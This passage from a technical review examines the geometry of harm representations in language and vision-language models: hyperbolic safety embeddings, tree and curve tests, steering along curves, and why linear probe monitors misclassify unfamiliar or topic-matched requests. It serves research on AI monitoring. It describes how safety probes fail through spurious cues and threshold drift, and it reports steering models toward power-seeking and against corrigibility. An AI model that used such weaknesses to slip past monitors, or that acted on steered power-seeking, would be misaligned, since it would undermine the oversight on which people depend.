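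Adding detail can also make something safe. "How to kill" is more general than "how to kill a Python process", and a stabbing is more general than an actor pretending to be stabbed on stage. If distance from the origin measured specificity, these harmless examples should lie farther out than the alarming general ones.

Distance from the origin in HySAC also doesn't consistently measure level of detail. HySAC places images farther from the origin than their captions because a photograph shows more detail than a sentence describes. Yet it also places unsafe captions farther out than safe photographs, even though the captions give less detail.

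How far out a caption is placed might partly reflect its length. In the bathroom pair, the unsafe caption has 24 words and the safe one has 11. If unsafe captions are usually longer, a model could reduce some of the training loss by moving long captions outwards. Comparing long harmless captions with short harmful ones would show how much of HyPE's accuracy depends on length.

Pairing each unsafe item with one safe item is a further simplification. *SafeR-CLIP* reports that forcing each unsafe concept towards a single preset safe target disrupts what CLIP has already learned. It instead redirects each concept to its closest safe alternative. HySAC's retrieval test also relies on single pairs, so it counts any safe image other than the paired one as wrong, however suitable.

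### Whether the trained models use their cones

A model can satisfy an entailment loss without learning a hierarchy. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) examined seven released versions of three hyperbolic image-text models, MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. It did not examine HySAC, but HySAC uses the same cone formula and value of K.

The quantity u = √κ‖x‖ determines how far the geometry departs from flat space. The largest value measured for any image was 0.37, where the distortion is about 2%; the distortion reaches 10% only at u = 0.84. The hyperbolic models therefore worked in a nearly flat part of the space.

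Most of the cones used in training were also close to their maximum half-angle of 90°, and those of captions had reached it. Lowering the curvature, κ, widens the cones without moving any embedding. A caption whose embedding has length 1 has a cone with a half-angle of 12° when κ = 1, 39° when κ = 0.1 and 90° when κ = 0.04. Kim and colleagues found that the entailment loss pushed κ down during training. Removing this loss slowed the fall but did not stop it.

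They then took 100 pairs of classes, one general and one specific, and checked how often the specific class lay farther from the origin. None of the released models did detectably better on the true pairs than on random pairings of the same classes. The test could have missed a modest effect, since it reliably detects only differences of at least about 13.5 percentage points.

HySAC may have the same problem. In training, κ starts at 1 and can fall to 0.1, and Poppi and colleagues do not report its final value. At 0.1, every item shorter than about 0.63 would have a cone with a half-angle of 90°. That would include most safe images, because the classifier works only if most of them are shorter than its 0.53 threshold. Even if κ stayed at 1, the distortion at a length of 0.53 would be only about 4%.

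Cones this wide could still produce HySAC's four layers. If φ is at most 90°, the triangle formed by the origin, x and y has an angle of at least 90° at x. The side opposite that angle, from the origin to y, is the longest, so y is farther from the origin than x. The loss can therefore push unsafe captions farther out than safe images without creating narrow, nested cones, and HyPE needs only this difference in distance.

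The contrastive loss meanwhile works against the layers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, show this by splitting distance into two parts. At curvature −1, if two items lie at distances a and b from the origin and θ is the angle between them as seen from there, then

cosh d = cosh(b − a) + sinh a × sinh b × (1 − cos θ).

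When θ is zero, d is the gap between a and b. If a safe image lies at 0.5 and its unsafe caption at 0.6 in the same direction, the contrastive loss can bring them closer only by shrinking the 0.1 gap that separates safe from unsafe.

Luo and colleagues match items by angle alone and use a different cone, which requires a larger gap in distance when the angle is larger. They also penalise a caption whose cone contains an unrelated image. HySAC's entailment loss has no such penalty, so an unsafe caption could lie in the cones of many safe images unrelated to it. Luo and colleagues' model outperformed earlier hyperbolic models on most standard tests, but they did not train it on safety data.

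### Imposed and discovered geometry

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which builds on models of this family, describes their hierarchy of concepts as emerging naturally from the geometry. HySAC's results contradict this for safety, since redirection almost disappeared without the loss that imposes the order. An imposed geometry can still be useful, and HyPE shows that it can allow detection with very little computation. But it is evidence about what training can produce, and the hierarchy account is about how models represent harm without being trained to use a hierarchy.

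Ordinary CLIP shows little sign of HySAC's order. Kim and colleagues recovered the lengths that embeddings had before being scaled to 1 in three CLIP models of different sizes. Captions of whole images tended to have shorter embeddings than captions of single regions. The hierarchy requires the reverse, because region captions are supposed to be more general. This comparison did not involve unsafe content, but it suggests that specific items do not naturally tend to lie farther out.

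CLIP already encoded some information about safety before any hyperbolic training. Maljkovic and colleagues found that, on average, 78% of a prompt's five nearest neighbours in CLIP shared its label, safe or harmful, compared with 91% in HySAC. Such clustering is compatible with a direction, a region or a hierarchy. To decide between them, researchers have to measure the activations of models that had no geometric training, as they have done for tree structure in ordinary language models.

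Researchers could test HySAC's premise that unsafe content is naturally more specific than safe content by training another model on the same data with the order reversed, placing unsafe content near the origin and safe content farther out. If the reversed model learned its order just as easily and detected harm just as well, HySAC's success would not be evidence for the premise. If it did much worse, that would be the first good evidence for it.

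## Measurements of tree structure and curvature in ordinary language models

HySAC's hierarchy came from its training, so it can't show how a model without such training arranges kinds of harm. Researchers have found some good evidence of both trees and curves in ordinary language models, but almost all of it involves concepts other than harm, such as animals, weekdays and the number of characters in a line. The main study that used harmful prompts relied on plots that can't distinguish a curved arrangement from a flat one.

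### Right angles between levels of a hierarchy

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known geometric account of hierarchy. The account concerns a model's last step, which turns the final activation h into a probability for every token. Each token has a vector g, called its unembedding, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(h·g).

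Suppose the vector a represents "animal". Adding a to h multiplies each token's weight by e^(a·g). This should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of "tiger" and "dog", or of any other two animal words, so a·g must be the same for all of them. The vectors g for animal words therefore lie in a hyperplane perpendicular to a.

Park and colleagues conclude that the step from "animal" to "mammal" stays within this slice. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). By similar reasoning, the step from "plant" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "bird" to "mammal". Angles depend on the choice of coordinates, and the researchers chose coordinates in which the vector for reading a concept is also the vector for steering it.

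In this account, a category such as "type of animal" is a polytope with mammal, bird, reptile and fish at its corners. This polytope is largely unrelated to the Safety Polytope, whose flat sides separate safe activations from unsafe ones.

Park and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 models with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that records which English words are kinds of which others. They found the predicted right angles, at least approximately. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both the right angles and the polytopes are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. A longer version of this critique reports that the same polytopes appear when random numbers replace the model's unembeddings.

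The step from a category to its subcategory can be perpendicular to the category's vector even when the word vectors are random. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so suppose that "tiger", "dog", "trout" and "pike" have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Averaging all four gives (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) for "animal", and averaging the first two gives (½, ½, 0, 0) for "mammal". The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to "animal". The step would also be perpendicular if we grouped "tiger" with "pike" instead of "dog". The right angle therefore shows only that one list of words is part of the other, which the researcher already knew.

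Park and colleagues use a more elaborate method than averaging to estimate their vectors, but the result with random numbers suggests that the problem remains. Right angles would probably appear however somebody sorted words for crimes into violence and deception.

The method also can't handle requests. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, which excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on a whole sentence rather than a single token, as in the difference between asking how to get into one's own email account and an ex-wife's. The paper proposes a linear method for middle layers and longer names.

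### A hierarchy that comes from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but give it a simpler explanation. Related words appear near each other in text more often than unrelated ones, and this alone is enough to produce a tree.

They measure how often two words occur together with

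M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of the two words and P₁₂ is the frequency of finding both within a short stretch of text. If each word has a frequency of 0.01, chance alone would give 0.0001 for the pair. If the actual figure is 0.0003, M is 0.0002/0.0002 = 1. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet.

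Word2vec, an early method for computing word embeddings, in effect builds its vectors from a table of these values. Suppose the table for "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" has 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant with an animal. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts plants with animals, returns the same pattern multiplied by 1.1. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate flower from tree and bird from fish, are multiplied by only 0.5. These multiples are the table's eigenvalues. The embeddings spread further along patterns with larger eigenvalues, so they differ more between plants and animals than within each group.

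Nava and Wyart proved that the same order holds in any balanced binary tree if M is positive and always falls with distance. They also sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and found this coarse-to-fine pattern in both word2vec and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B.

Nava and Wyart's account also explains only some of the right angles. In the ideal version, "bird" and "fish" are equally far from "animal" and from "plant", so the step from "plant" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "fish" to "bird". But the step from "animal" to "bird" isn't perpendicular to "animal". With the rate of decay they fitted to one tree of organisms, the angle would be about 127°. This doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues, because their vectors summarise whole lists of words rather than single words.

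Word2vec's vectors can form a tree even though word2vec doesn't reason about categories, so finding a tree in a language model's vectors is weak evidence that the model uses one. If news reports mention shootings together with stabbings more often than with phishing, shooting and stabbing will have similar vectors even in a system with no concept of violence. Anyone who finds a tree of harms in a language model should check whether word2vec contains the same tree. Co-occurrence could explain some of the grouping among the OLMo model's harm directions, but not the part that was present before training.

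### Testing distances with four points

Gromov hyperbolicity is a more general test of whether a set of distances could have come from any tree. It uses four points at a time. There are three ways to divide four points into two pairs, and for each way we add up the distances within the two pairs. The score δ is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums.

In a tree, δ is always zero. For example, if poisoning and shooting sit under violence, and phishing and forgery sit under deception, siblings are 2 steps apart and other pairs are 4 apart. Pairing each harm with its sibling gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the other two pairings both give 4 + 4 = 8. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, so here it is 0. The corners of a square don't fit a tree. If the sides have length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is about 0.41. Dividing by the largest distance, 1.41, gives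 a relative score of 0.29 that doesn't depend on the size of the square.

In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a score of this kind for every prompt at every layer of ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 818,904 scores. Each score used 2,000 random sets of four tokens from the same prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the typical score was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 at the final layer. Scores dropped from the middle layers to the end in every combination of model and test set, and they conclude that final layers are more tree-like.

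Training on a particular subject also affected the score. On programming problems, the final-layer score was 0.676 in the base model and 0.438 in a version specialised for code. The number of parameters made little difference.

These scores can't come from the formula printed in the paper. For ordinary straight-line distances, the relative score can't exceed 0.29, the value for a square, and for distances of any kind it can't exceed 0.5. Omitting the factor of one half would raise the first limit only to 0.59. The scores must come from a different calculation or a mistake, so the comparison between layers is hard to interpret until the researchers explain the difference.

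The atlas contains no evidence about harm, because its four test sets measure mathematics, programming, common-sense reasoning and truthfulness. Its points are also tokens within one prompt, so running the same test on harmful requests would show whether the words of a request form a tree, not whether the model represents poisoning and shooting as branches of violence.

Researchers could instead use one point for each kind of harm, such as its average activation. But a low score still wouldn't show a hierarchy, because a hierarchy needs intermediate levels and the four-point score doesn't test for them. If four kinds of harm are unrelated, with perpendicular vectors of equal length, all the distances between them are the same, so the three sums are equal and δ is 0. These points fit a tree, but every branch starts from the centre and there are no levels in between. Random points in thousands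 of dimensions are nearly equidistant, so they would also get a low score.

### What strong evidence for a curve looks like

The evidence for curvature is much better, at least for one quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

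A linear probe predicted the count after an early layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to cover 95% of their variation. A linear probe can therefore predict the count accurately even though the model doesn't represent it as a single direction.

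A linear probe can accurately predict position along a curve because it needs only one coordinate that rises along the curve. For example, if points are spread evenly along a third of a circle, from 60° below the horizontal to 60° above it, their height alone predicts their angle with an R² of 0.997. Similarly, a probe that predicted the severity of harmful requests very accurately would not show whether severity lies on a line or a curve.

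The curve bends through several dimensions, which plausibly lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinct while activations stay about the same length. If the 150 counts were spaced along a straight line instead, either the highest counts would need very large activations or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the six-dimensional subspace from the activations, which made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. In another test, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

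They also traced how the model uses the curve. Some of its attention heads (the separate parts of an attention step) rotate the curve for the current count so that it nearly aligns with a similar curve for the line's total width. The match is strongest when the line is almost full. A single direction couldn't support this mechanism, because values along one direction can be scaled or shifted but not rotated.

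The character count is easier to study than severity because it has a known order and a correct value for every token, and severity has neither. The count also takes many more values than the seven weekdays, so the researchers could more easily see where intermediate values fall. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B, but they acknowledge that it is still an open problem whether such structures meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

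A curve can also look like a collection of directions. In Claude, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder split the character count into ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. If the same method found ten harm features in a model, they might be ten kinds of harm or ten sections of a single curve.

### Why plots of refusal can suggest a curve

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) claim that refusal is nonlinear after studying six Llama, Qwen2 and Bloom models with up to about three billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token for harmful and harmless prompts. They did not sort the prompts by whether the model refused, so the study measures how the two sets of prompts differ rather than refusal itself.

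Hildebrandt and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep points near the neighbours they had in the full space. They then measured how well the harmful and harmless prompts separated, using a score that is zero for complete overlap and about −1 for tight, distant clusters. At each model's best layer, the scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE, and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. The researchers take the nonlinear methods' better scores as evidence that the underlying structure is nonlinear.

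But these methods can get better scores on data with no curvature. The score is the average distance within the groups minus the average distance between them, after rescaling, so lower is better. Suppose two harmless prompts lie at 0 and 2 on a straight line, and two harmful ones at 4 and 6. The score is −0.45. If a plotting method moves them to 0, 0.2, 5.8 and 6, the score becomes −0.96. A threshold of 3 separates the groups in both cases. The second plot looks more convincing only because the method has moved neighbours closer together, which t-SNE and UMAP tend to do.

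Shapes in such plots are unreliable for a similar reason. If points lie evenly along a straight line, each point's nearest neighbours are the ones on either side of it. Bending the line into an arc doesn't change those neighbours, so a method that mainly preserves neighbours may not keep the line straight. Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that the apparent subgroups of harmful prompts in one Qwen2 layer may be finer types of harm, but these subgroups also need to be checked in the full space.

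PCA also poorly represents the direction account. It ignores the labels, and Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction was far from the direction of greatest variation, so PCA may discard much of what separates the prompts. In the smallest Qwen2 model, PCA separated the prompts best at the first layer. The model has done little processing by then, so differences in vocabulary or punctuation are a more likely explanation than refusal.

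A proper comparison would fit a linear and a nonlinear probe to the full activations and test both on prompts from new sources. Even if the nonlinear probe did better, this would only show that the boundary is curved, which is the assumption behind BarrierSteer's networks. The activations could still form two ordinary clusters.

### Curveball steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered models along curves. They first tried to measure how curved the activations are. For each concept, they trained several networks that compress an activation into a short list of numbers z and then reconstruct the activation from z. They used these networks to find the shortest path between pairs of activations. The distortion ratio is the length of this path divided by the straight-line distance between the two values of z. Ratios well above 1 were common, and Raval and colleagues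 conclude that the activations don't form a flat space.

The ratio doesn't measure curvature, because the two lengths belong to different spaces. The path's length depends on distances between reconstructed activations, while the straight-line distance is between compressed ones. Suppose z is a single number and the network reconstructs the activation 5z. The points z = 0 and z = 1 are 1 apart before reconstruction and 5 apart afterwards, so the ratio is 5 even though the path is straight. The method also lengthens paths wherever the networks disagree. A better ratio would divide the path's length by the straight-line distance between the same two activations, which gives 1.57 for opposite points on a circle.

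The steering method itself, Curveball, uses a version of PCA that includes products of an activation's entries. It compares activations x and y by

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p,

with p equal to 2 or 3. If x and y are single numbers, p is 2 and γ is 1, this equals x²y² + 2xy + 1, which is the dot product of (x², √2x, 1) and (y², √2y, 1). The formula therefore treats each activation as if it had extra, squared coordinates. Raval and colleagues kept 20 dimensions of this larger space and computed the difference in means between two classes there. They moved the current activation in the direction of this difference, by a distance that they varied to set the strength of the steering. They then converted the result back into an ordinary activation and restored whatever the 20 dimensions had left out.

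A straight step in the larger space can be a curved one in the original space. Suppose the activations lie on the parabola (x, x²) and the method raises x by 1. This adds (1, 3) at the point (1, 1) but (1, 5) at (2, 4). Ordinary steering would add the same vector at both points, which would move at least one of them off the curve.

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with straight-line steering on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The last four give the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

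| Concept | Llama, straight | Llama, Curveball | Phi, straight | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

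Curveball did better than straight-line steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. Its advantage was clearest on the four behaviours, which come from tests of risks from advanced AI. Power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) are the most relevant to safety. Curveball roughly tripled the effect on power-seeking in Llama but did slightly worse than straight-line steering on corrigibility.

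The corrigibility result for Phi is large enough to need checking. An increase of 93.4 points is possible only if the model chose the corrigible answer less than 7% of the time before steering, which would be odd for a model trained to be helpful. The paper also describes these figures in one place as maximum probabilities rather than increases. If they are, the gain could be much smaller.

Even a real advantage for Curveball wouldn't establish that the activations lie on a curve. When Raval and colleagues grouped the corrigibility activations into clusters, the best steering direction varied between clusters and differed from the overall one. Either a smooth curve or several flat regions with different directions would produce this result. Also, none of the eight concepts is the harmfulness of a request. A model's answers about wanting power concern its own conduct, and the model might represent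 them quite differently from a user's request for help with fraud.

### Steering that passes through the values in between

If a concept lies on a curve, moving along the curve should take the model through its intermediate values in order. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the model's usual output probabilities, then compared steering along the first curve with steering in a straight line.

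Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes went to unrelated words. For weekdays, the outputs' total deviation from those the model produces naturally was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and on average the deviation was 2.8 times smaller along the curve.

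They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs without requiring those activations to be on the fitted curve. The resulting paths matched the curve better than straight lines did (for weekdays, R² was 0.77 compared with 0.42). This makes it less likely that the curve is only a product of the fitting method.

The weekday result is still compatible with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that the ring of weekdays is seven separate clusters. A curve fitted through the averages for each day goes from Monday through Tuesday to Wednesday, so the outputs will come in order even if nothing meaningful lies between the days. The results for ages are more persuasive because ages take many more values.

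Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal for future work because their method needs a concept whose values have a known order and outputs that name those values. An answer of "Tuesday" shows directly where the model is on the curve. But a refusal would look much the same for burglary and for mass murder, so it shows only that the request was on the wrong side of some boundary.

### The missing experiment

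None of these studies tested whether harmful requests form a tree, or whether their severity follows a curve. Hildebrandt and colleagues used harmful prompts but treated harm as a single category. Yang, Hu and colleagues cite a method that uses curvature to detect adversarial prompts, but such a detector could be useful whatever shape harmfulness has.

A test for curvature would need requests of graded severity. Researchers could choose 40 topics and write ten requests for each, from harmless to extremely harmful, with the same length and sentence form. One series might start with clearing mould from a bathroom and end with poisoning a building's occupants. Human raters would rate the severity of every request. The researchers would then fit a straight line and a curve to the activations for 30 of the topics and see which better predicts where requests on the other ten fall. If severity is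 curved, requests of middling severity should lie near the curve and away from the straight line between the two extremes. A second set of requests, graded by something harmless such as the difficulty of a recipe, would show whether any graded series produces the same bend.

The next step would be to move the activation for a mild request towards a severe one, once in a straight line and once along the curve, with random paths of equal length as a control. At each point, the model would rate the request's harmfulness from 0 to 10, and the researchers would separately record whether it refuses. If severity is a direction, the ratings should rise steadily along the straight line. If it is a curve, they should rise steadily along the curve but become erratic on the straight line. If the model only distinguishes a safe region from everything outside it, the ratings on both paths should stay low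 and then jump.

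## How probe monitors behave on unfamiliar and borderline requests

A probe monitor must work on requests its developers have never seen, whether harmfulness is a direction, a region or a hierarchy. Unfamiliar requests are also a good test of what the probe has learned. A probe that detects harmfulness itself, rather than something correlated with it in the training data, should keep working when the wording, format and source of the requests change.

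A probe may fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. Harmful requests then still score higher than harmless ones, and moving the threshold fixes the problem. If the probe instead learned a poor direction from its training data, another linear probe trained on better data should succeed. Geometry is the cause only if linear probes keep failing on data from new sources while probes with curved or many-sided boundaries succeed. So far, thresholds and training data explain most of the known failures, and there is little evidence that geometry explains any of them.

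### New sources and changed wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-token activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from one of two collections of dangerous questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources, but only 0 to 31% accurate on HarmBench and 0.4 to 43% on AdvBench.

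Both of these test sets contain only harmful requests, so accuracy here is the detection rate at one threshold, which may have been poorly chosen. But one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly collection and only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Lowering the threshold would not easily fix this probe, because it already flags harmless text more often than harmful text.

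A more likely explanation is that the probes partly learned to tell questions from commands. The harmful training examples were mostly questions, while the Alpaca examples were mostly commands. The requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are also mostly commands.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless.

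Sentence form clearly matters, but some of the replacements were strange. The instructions to GPT-4o called for words that resembled the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A language model could reasonably treat this as a misspelling of something suspicious. A fuller test would also include rephrased versions of the harmful requests, to check whether the probes still flag them.

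Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only compare how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless texts. These were 84 to 100% accurate on familiar sources, so vocabulary was enough to solve the original task, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary.

On Gemma-3-4B, using a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, did not help. It matched the linear probe on familiar requests and also misclassified at least 70% of the harmless versions. The language models did much better when asked directly, correctly identifying 96.5 to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests as harmful. So the models could provide the information that the probes lacked, at least for ordinary requests.

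Asking the model to classify a request before reading its activations can help a probe detect harmful inputs from unfamiliar datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message and trained a linear probe on the instruction's last token. They used nine datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, and tested the probe on each one after leaving it out of training. AUROC rose by an average of 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked almost as well as asking whether the input was malicious.

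In Gemma, the instruction also raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93 when directions were tested on a source left out of fitting. David and Fomin conclude that the instruction aligns directions that had differed between sources. If so, whether a model seems to have one harm direction or several depends partly on what researchers ask it to do. But this alignment can't fully explain the improvement in detection, because Llama gained the most even though its directions already had an AUROC of 0.93 on new sources without the instruction.

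### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) compared harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz followed Llorente-Saguer's method, fitting difference-in-means probes to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests.

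Across five models, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, it was between 0.70 and 0.86. Depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the pairs, but at their thresholds the probes blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

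Four invented scores show how a probe can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor monitor:

| Request | Score | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread malware | 9 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Analyse malware | 7 | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Allowed |
| Break into a house | 5 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| Test one's own lock | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

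Each harmful request scores two points above its harmless partner. But a threshold low enough to flag the burglary request also flags the malware analyst's request, so no threshold classifies every request correctly.

A different direction could perfectly separate the activations that produced these scores. Suppose the first coordinate measures how dangerous the topic is and the second measures whether the requested action is harmful. The four requests are then (8, 1), (8, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). A probe that adds the coordinates gives the scores in the table, while a probe that uses only the second gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training on AdvBench and Alpaca favours the first coordinate because the two collections differ so much in topic.

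Schwarz's further tests mostly support this explanation. Choosing new thresholds using other matched pairs still left the average of the miss and false alarm rates at 23 to 33%, so the thresholds were only part of the problem. Three other classifiers trained on the original data, two of them nonlinear, blocked at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but missed 33 to 80% of the harmful ones.

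Better training data helped much more. In the three models tested, linear and nonlinear classifiers trained on matched pairs had AUROCs of 0.98 or higher on held-out pairs. A method similar to linear discriminant analysis, trained on 3,008 requests from 43 categories without any matched pairs, reached at least 0.945 and ranked all 70 pairs correctly. This method also averaged activations over tokens and used the chat template, so the better data may not explain all of the improvement. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same categories, it still blocked 13 to 26% of the matched harmless requests, so threshold drift remained even after the direction had improved.

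Matching requests by topic does not remove every clue in the wording. A word-count classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca was close to chance on the matched pairs, with an AUROC of 0.54, so the activation probes had learned something beyond vocabulary. But when Schwarz trained the word-count classifier on other matched pairs, its AUROC reached 0.955, and the activation probes had no detectable advantage. Language models wrote the pairs and may have used similar phrases across the legitimate requests.

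Schwarz's probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's innocent questions, compared with 40 to 80% for Wang and colleagues' probes. The models and thresholds differed, but sentence form may also have contributed, since Schwarz's harmful training examples were commands, not questions. Schwarz's probes blocked most legitimate requests on dangerous topics, so a developer who relied on XSTest would have wrongly expected almost no false alarms.

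### Reusing a probe and its threshold

Developers would like to keep a probe when they replace a model with a further-trained version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was instruction-tuned, and the other was trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The requests used to train the probes all came from XSTest, in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words.

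The difference-in-means direction rotated by 17 to 35° between each base model and its successors, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated distinctions, such as long versus short prompts, rotated by similar amounts when the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, so the rotation was not specific to harm.

The probes also kept more of the separation between harmful and harmless scores than the angles would predict. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, they kept 88 to 98% of it. They would have kept 82 to 86% if the separation had been multiplied by the cosine of the angle, as in the simple calculation for Llorente-Saguer's rotated directions.

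One possible reason is that a probe is unaffected by changes perpendicular to its weights. For example, if the difference in means changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6), it turns by 31°, but a probe with weights (1, 0) still measures a gap of 1. Lee and Kondor (2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) call these perpendicular directions probe-invisible and propose ignoring them when comparing two models. The angle can therefore be large even when a monitor has deteriorated little, so it is safer to test the monitor directly.

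New requests reduced the probes' performance more than new models did. Tsatsos tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. On the base models, AUROC was 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.88–0.93 on XSTest. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

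Training data again seems to be partly responsible. On XSTest, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, but on OR-Bench the lead was as small as 0.03 for one model. OR-Bench's labels also come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent mistakes may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. This gap may exaggerate the difference between the datasets. The probes for this test were trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, few enough that a direction in thousands of dimensions could fit any labels perfectly. If Tsatsos set the threshold using those same prompts' scores, it was probably too high for any new prompt, even one in XSTest's style.

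Probes can also flag more harmless prompts than their thresholds were set to allow. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 instructions from Dolly to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged about 20% of harmless prompts from real users. This gap is too large to be due to chance, since a threshold set on 200 prompts to flag 5% would usually have a true rate between about 2% and 8%.

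Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target, but it also revealed types of jailbreak that the detectors mostly missed, in some cases despite a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues then changed the example prompts that some detectors use for comparison, which could improve detection of one type of jailbreak but weaken it for others. A developer would need to recheck every type after such a change, even if average detection had improved.

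### Harm that develops over a conversation

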